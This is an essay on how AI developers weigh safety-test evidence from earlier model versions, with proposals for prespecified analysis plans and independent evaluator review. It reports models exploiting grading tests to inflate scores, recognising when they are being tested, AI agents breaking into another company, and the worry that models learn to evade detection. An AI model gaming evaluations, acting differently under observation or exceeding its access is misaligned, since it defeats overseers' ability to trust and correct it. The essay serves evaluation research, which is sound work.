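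A number can give a false impression of precision, and some evidence has no natural count. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 can't replace its researchers mainly because its staff used the model every day and it didn't seem close to doing so. Calling that the equivalent of 500 test runs would be artificial. It is better to report such evidence separately than to hide it in a weight.

Many AI evaluations report no uncertainty at all, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes as part of the status quo. That paper recommends mostly frequentist methods. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a Bayesian alternative in which the developer reports an average score with a credible interval and keeps sampling until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. The method can reuse earlier evidence "when justified", but the developer has to work out what would justify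 doing so.

### When an earlier version is a fair guide

Old runs deserve close to full weight when the developer changed nothing that could affect the failure being tested. Moving the same model to faster hardware might qualify, if a short check shows that its outputs are the same. Old runs deserve less weight after retraining, which can change behavior well outside the area the developer was trying to improve.

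The developer needs a separate weight for the earlier model's results on each risk. For example, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A single weight for all of Opus 5's safety results would have been too low for some risks and too high for others.

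New tools and permissions can make earlier safety evidence unreliable even if the model is unchanged. A model that could only describe an attack might carry it out once it can run code. Opus 5 has almost the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic allows it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5's record of blocked requests is therefore no guide to how people will use that permission. The EU code lists further training, extra tools, more computing power while the model runs, and new uses among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment.

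It also matters whether the evidence is about what a model can do or what it tends to do. If Mythos 5 can't guide a team through making a new weapon, a model that is weaker in every relevant way probably can't either. A stronger model's results therefore give a useful upper bound on a new model's capacity for misuse, provided the new one is weaker. They don't give an upper bound on its tendencies, because a less capable model may be more willing to break rules.

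Developers can also borrow evidence within a single release. Anthropic ran its Opus 5 tests of AI research ability on an earlier snapshot that it judged representative of the final model. By treating those results as results for the final model, it effectively gave them full weight. The outside evaluator METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and according to thezvi, that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's results may overstate the released model's ability, which is the safer direction for an error, but they don't show whether later training weakened the safeguards.

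### When clean runs are worth less than their number

The calculation for 2,994 runs assumes that the runs are independent. Safety tests often repeat one scenario with small changes in wording, and a model that handles one version well will usually handle the others. In an extreme case, 3,000 runs consist of 300 scenarios with ten wordings each, and all ten succeed or fail together, so the test contains only 300 independent results. If the model fails in 1 scenario in 1,000, it passes this test 74% of the time, compared with 5% if all 3,000 runs were independent.

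*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, both from 2022, show how to assess software without assuming that tests are independent. The second paper argues that an assessor who doubts the statistical model should draw a conservative conclusion. When an AI developer can't tell how closely its test runs are related, the simplest precaution is to count scenarios instead of runs.

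Tests can also be easier than real use. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a direct request but give the same information after a user gradually changes the context. If failures are three times as common in real use as in testing, a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 in real use passes a 2,994-run test 37% of the time. With full borrowing as well, it passes 72% of the time.

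Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. Anthropic found elevated levels of this awareness in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. It used realistic test environments to reduce the problem and thought the awareness was unlikely to have changed the overall conclusion. Borrowing evidence from an earlier model makes this problem harder to notice. If both versions behave better in tests than in use, their test results will match, which will look like a reason to give the old runs more weight.

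### Estimating how much versions differ

A developer with results from several AI model versions can use a hierarchical statistical model to estimate how much failure rates vary between them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has developed a framework called HiBayES for applying hierarchical models to AI evaluations. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) used hierarchical regressions to compare AI tutors. Each participant tried each system several times, so treating every session as independent would have made the results look too certain. The study measured teaching quality, so it is a precedent for handling related test results but not for borrowing safety evidence from older models.

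Suppose a developer ran the same 10,000 tests on each of five earlier versions and counted 2, 0, 5, 1 and 12 failures. Pooling the results gives 20 failures in 50,000 runs, or 0.4 per 1,000. On that basis, the next version's failure rate would almost certainly be below the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the developer could clear it without testing.

But the results vary far more than chance would explain, and the last version probably exceeded the limit. A simple hierarchical calculation, which fits a gamma distribution to the five failure rates, gives the next version about a 9% chance of exceeding the limit. The developer would need roughly 590 runs without a failure to reduce that chance to 5%.

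This is much safer than pooling, but a model that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would still pass 590 runs about 55% of the time. The developer can accept a test this short only if it trusts the estimate, based on five models, that 91% of such versions are safe. That estimate also depends on the next version being typical of the same family. If a new training method caused the rise in failures and the next version also uses it, the 12 failures are more relevant than the four earlier results.

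A developer with only one or two earlier versions has to assume how much results vary between versions, as a sponsor with few earlier trials does between trials. That assumption determines how much weight the earlier evidence gets, so the developer is in effect choosing the weight, but less visibly than by setting it directly.

### Lessons from replacing older software

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long had to judge how far an old system's record applies to its replacement. One of their methods, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor state only the beliefs they can defend instead of inventing a complete prior. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favorable result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes the method's application in 2020 to a system that replaces an older one or moves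 to a new environment after working elsewhere, a problem that Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues worked on.

Using a developer's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the developer is certain that the new version is no worse. For example, suppose the old version's failure rate was equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 2 in 1,000, and the new version has had 1,000 clean runs. With the old beliefs as the prior, the probability that the new version is within the limit of 1 in 1,000 is 87%.

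Now suppose the developer improved the worse possibility from 2 failures in 1,000 to 1.1. The new version is at least as good as the old one in every case, but the correct probability is only 73%. A model that fails 1.1 times in 1,000 is still over the limit, but it is much more likely to get through 1,000 runs without a failure, so the test is less likely to catch it.

Conservative inference guards against this by assuming the worst about anything the assessor left unstated. Suppose a developer can defend only the belief that the new version probably fails no more than 1 time in 10,000. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability at exactly 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable failure rate is hardest to detect.

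| Confidence before testing that the model fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that it is within the limit | Chance of passing if it fails 1 time in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 1,731 | 17.7% |
| 90% | 830 | 43.6% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

A developer that starts with 50% confidence that the model is within the limit needs more clean runs than one that starts from the uniform prior, even though the uniform prior gives this only a 0.1% chance. This is because the uniform prior puts most of its probability on very high failure rates, which a few clean runs rule out.

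The method makes conservative assumptions about what the assessor leaves out, but it includes no check on the stated confidence. If that confidence is 95%, the developer doesn't have to test at all. Two thousand clean runs of an earlier version would not justify the confidence in any row of the table, because from a uniform prior they give only 18% confidence that even the earlier version fails at most 1 time in 10,000. Reaching 80% would take about 16,000 clean runs, even without allowing for changes between versions. Deciding who should set the confidence and who should check it is therefore as important as the method.

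Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a long period without failures. Starting from a uniform prior, 2,994 clean runs give a 75% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 uses, but only a 3% chance of none in the next 100,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case value of this kind of probability across a range of possible analyses. It would be useful for AI developers to report that value alongside the failure rate, since a model may reach 100,000 uses soon after release. Like the other software results, the figure depends on test runs that resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for a general-purpose AI model than for a system with one fixed task.

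## Applying prespecification and independent review to AI safety tests

The FDA can compare a sponsor's final analysis with the plan the sponsor filed before the trial. Most AI safety tests have no such plan on file, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer chose the scoring rules, the pass mark or the weight given to earlier results before or after seeing the outcome. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, describes preregistration (filing an analysis plan in advance) as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

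### Three answers from one test

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it expects the model to complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the grading tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the answer.

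The estimate depends on how METR scores those runs. The last column applies an invented safety rule that requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Result under a 50-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Within the limit |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over the limit, but very uncertain |
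| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Over the limit |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

A plan filed in advance would have settled which figure was the main result. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, and METR (2026) had described its current suite of 228 tasks five months earlier, so the main result would have been 11.3 hours. METR published all three figures, but a developer testing its own model without a standing rule could have calculated all three and reported only the lowest.

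But the standard rule is also the most lenient one when a low score clears the model. It suits tests of which tasks a model can complete honestly. Someone worried about misuse or loss of control might want to know what the model can achieve by any means, including breaking into a grading system. Drug sponsors face a similar choice over patients who stop taking the drug. A plan for an AI test could also state when the measurement is void. For example, if reviewers find cheating in more than 10% of runs, the plan could treat the result as inconclusive and not let the model pass on it. METR had to make that judgment after seeing the data.

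Even with a prespecified plan, reviewers would have had to judge which runs were cheating. METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting the test, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A plan can name the reviewers and keep them from knowing how each decision affects the score, but it can't list every trick a model might find. It also can't replace the data lost when runs are discarded. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

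METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, largely because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests mostly on evidence borrowed from outside the test, with no stated weight. A plan could have specified beforehand how much that evidence should count if the test failed.

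### How developers can select favorable results

AI developers have more chances to select results than drug companies do, because they can repeat most tests in hours. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This resembles a sponsor that borrows only its best earlier study. The same paper reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and did not disclose this until it announced its o3 model. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Both cases concern capability scores, which developers want to be high, whereas they would have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities.

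A developer can lower a model's score by giving it too few resources. OpenAI's playbook cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could therefore report a true result that understates the model's ability to carry out attacks.

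The format of the questions can also change the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested the same models with the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice version, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the open-ended one. The paper found that the choice of scoring method can create an apparent safety effect or reverse one.

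Suppose a model just over the safety limit has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the developer tries three independent versions of the test and reports only a pass, the chance of false clearance rises to 14%, and with fifteen versions it rises to 54%. Real versions overlap, so the true figures would be lower. This can happen without any intent to mislead. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one may only be improving the experiment, but may also have kept the prompt that gave the expected answer. Its template therefore requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried and on which models.

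Researchers have complained for years about how AI test results are reported, and *EvalCards* (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the subject published since 2018. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a developer should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with that standard and found large differences between developers. Some of the recommended information appeared in no report, though security concerns may explain some of the gaps. Even a complete report describes only the tests the developer chose to include, so a reader also needs to know which tests the developer planned to run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publicly registering the hypotheses, methods, decision criteria and expected result before running a test.

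### The clinical safeguards as steps in a model release

The procedure below is a proposal that adapts FDA's requirements for borrowing. "Evaluator" means an outside organisation with no stake in the release.

| Step | Who would do it | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File a dated analysis plan | The developer writes it, and the evaluator or a government office keeps a copy | The plan |
| List all earlier tests, including failed and abandoned ones | The developer compiles the list, and the evaluator checks it | Test logs, records of computer use, and the staff who ran the tests |
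| Set the prior and the weight on earlier versions | The evaluator, separately for each risk | Raw results for earlier versions and a record of what changed in training |
| Set the pass rule | A regulator, or until one does so, the developer with the evaluator's published opinion | The developer's analysis of how much harm a failure could do |
| Simulate the procedure | The developer, with the evaluator rerunning the code | The simulation code |
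| Run the tests and compare the analysis with the plan | The evaluator, for at least a sample of the tests | The final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's reasoning traces |

The plan has to identify the exact model version, its tools, the prompts, the computing budget and how cheating, refusals and crashed runs will be scored. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report most of these afterwards, so its list would work as a template, but it doesn't ask them to file anything beforehand. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how little work filing can take. The researchers locked their whole specification in a version-control system before collecting data, so any later change would be visible. Their software checked the model's identifier after every response and stopped if it didn't match the plan. Their rules also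 forbade editing the original file if they found a flaw in a criterion after running the experiments.

Some plans would be dangerous to publish because they describe attacks. In those cases, the developer could give the plan only to the evaluator and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's file. Anyone who later received the file could use the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't changed it.

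An evaluator can check the developer's list of earlier tests against a random sample of its test logs. If the developer left a tenth of its logged test runs off the list, a random sample of 30 log entries would include at least one of the omitted runs 96% of the time. This works only if the evaluator can search the logs directly, because a developer that chooses which logs to hand over can also withhold the logs of the tests it left off the list.

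METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an informal precedent for using an informative prior. When OpenAI released the model, METR relied on its own earlier finding that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain severe risks. This was conditional on OpenAI having made no risk-critical changes to the model's design, training incentives or permissions. METR also measured the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. An outside party thus decided whether the old evidence still applied and collected some new evidence, but it did not set a numerical weight for the old evidence before taking the new measurement.

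The pass rule has to cover retests, since a developer that fails a test will usually patch the model and try again. If the patches don't work, three attempts at a 5% false-clearance rate each give the total false-clearance rate of 14% calculated earlier. Keeping the total at 5% requires 1.7% per attempt. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes preregistered gates for AI deployment, with stated rates of blocking safe systems and clearing risky ones. It includes a protocol but no experimental results yet.

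### Simulating a version that is worse than the last

Borrowing data from earlier tests is most tempting when the tests need human experts. Suppose a developer hires specialists to try to extract dangerous help from a model, and must show with 95% probability that fewer than 10% of such specialists would succeed. All 40 specialists who attacked the previous version failed. Starting from a uniform prior and allowing no successes, the developer needs 28 failed attacks on the new version without borrowing, 18 if the old attacks count at quarter weight, and 8 if they count at half weight.

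The table gives the chance that the new version passes.

| Share of specialists who could succeed | No borrowing, 28 attacks | Quarter weight, 18 attacks | Half weight, 8 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 57% | 70% | 85% |
| 10%, exactly at the limit | 5% | 15% | 43% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 30% | Below 0.01% | 0.2% | 6% |

A simulation that assumed the new version was as safe as the old one would produce only the top row, where borrowing appears to have no downside. In the third row, a model twice as easy to exploit as the limit allows passes about one time in six at half weight, because the analysis counts attacks on a different model. An evaluator who saw the whole table might accept quarter weight or ask for 20 more specialists.

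### Objections

A developer doesn't need a new plan for each model release. That matters because new versions arrive within weeks or months, and a sponsor can spend longer than that negotiating a single prior with FDA. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations, then registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 along with a rule for which future models would qualify. Six models met the rule after that date. The first served as the confirmatory test and the other five as exploratory tests. Nobody could have tuned the protocol to those six models, because they didn't exist yet. An evaluator can also assess a company over a fixed period instead of at each release, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

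Reviewing the evidence takes longer than filing a plan. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A plan could reduce this work by specifying which results matter, but it wouldn't reduce the work of investigating something nobody expected.

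That break-in also supports a second objection, that the worst hazards turn up in open-ended exploration. A list of prespecified tests would probably not have included a test for it. Clinical researchers deal with this by separating confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones, and the template for AI agent experiments does the same. A sensible rule for model releases would let a hazard stop a release however it was found, but allow only a planned test to clear one. Developers would then benefit from exploring less, so the evaluator should decide how much exploration to do.

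Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises the more basic worry that talk of auditing is premature. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She is right that a pass rule for a poor measure would give false confidence, but evaluators can still fix the question before they fix a threshold. Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, named four areas before starting its work at OpenAI in November, including whether training rewards a model for subverting its safeguards and whether such reasoning would be detectable (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It announced no numerical standard for any of them, but it can't quietly replace a question that produces an awkward answer.

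Prespecification helps least when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but OpenAI's playbook reports that in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. A plan could require this check and void the test if suspicion exceeds a set level. Publishing the full plan might make the problem worse, since later models could train on it.

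In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. A clean result would then fit both a safe model and a deceptive one, and a strict pass rule couldn't tell them apart. METR thinks that ruling out deception requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

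There is also no agreed failure rate for a plan to use, which leads to disputes like those over Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions. For the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). An agreed measurement would have made that threshold easier to apply.

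The 2.5% error rate in drug trials is a convention that became useful because everyone had to meet it. An AI developer could publish its own limit on the error rate now and let others criticise it. The comparison of chemical and biological risk reports suggests that developers could start more easily by publicly registering examples of evidence that would make them rate a model as riskier than expected.

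### Who could require it

Unlike drugs, which the FDA must approve, AI models can be released without a regulator's approval. Critics told CNBC that letting AI companies write their own rules is like letting pharmaceutical companies sell drugs without clearance (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

The European Commission comes closest to requiring prespecification and independent review of AI safety tests. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. These powers mostly apply after release. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to use standardised evaluation protocols, but it doesn't mention filing an analysis plan in advance. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary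 code also have to describe how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which sets part of the rule for passing a test but not how the results will be analysed.

In the United States, the legal means are at state level. OpenAI publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI as well as the EU code. Such a framework covers a company's general procedures, so each test would need a separate plan. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a company for a bad release, but it comes too late for anyone to check the evidence beforehand. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and it is uncertain whether they will require prespecified analyses. An auditor can compare an analysis with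 its plan only if the developer filed one.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes no pledge to specify an analysis in advance.

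Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting evaluators work inside their companies. Six METR staff have had office space at Anthropic since October, with tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk team. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This is probably enough access for most of the steps in the proposal. But in METR's first report under the arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. If a plan were on file, readers would also know which evidence METR had expected to rely on before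 the redactions.

Evaluators can differ in independence even within one company's program. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. An evaluator with such ties to the company should not set the prior.

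OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access". A program announced on 16 November gives four organisations separate, limited assignments. METR will examine one large training run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

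These limits would most weaken the list of earlier tests. An assessor who sees one training run can't tell what OpenAI tried elsewhere. Employees are the people most likely to remember an abandoned test, but they may hesitate to mention it. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

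The terms of publication also matter. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. METR had weaker protection when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a security flaw, as long as the report keeps the original failure beside the retest result.

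Neither the AI Act nor the voluntary arrangements require a prespecified analysis. The quickest way to add one is through the contract between a developer and its evaluator. OpenAI already agrees on a scope with each assessor before work starts, and the same document could include the scoring rules, the weight given to earlier results and the criterion for passing. If the developer later ignored the plan, the evaluator could publish how the analysis differed from it but could not stop the release.
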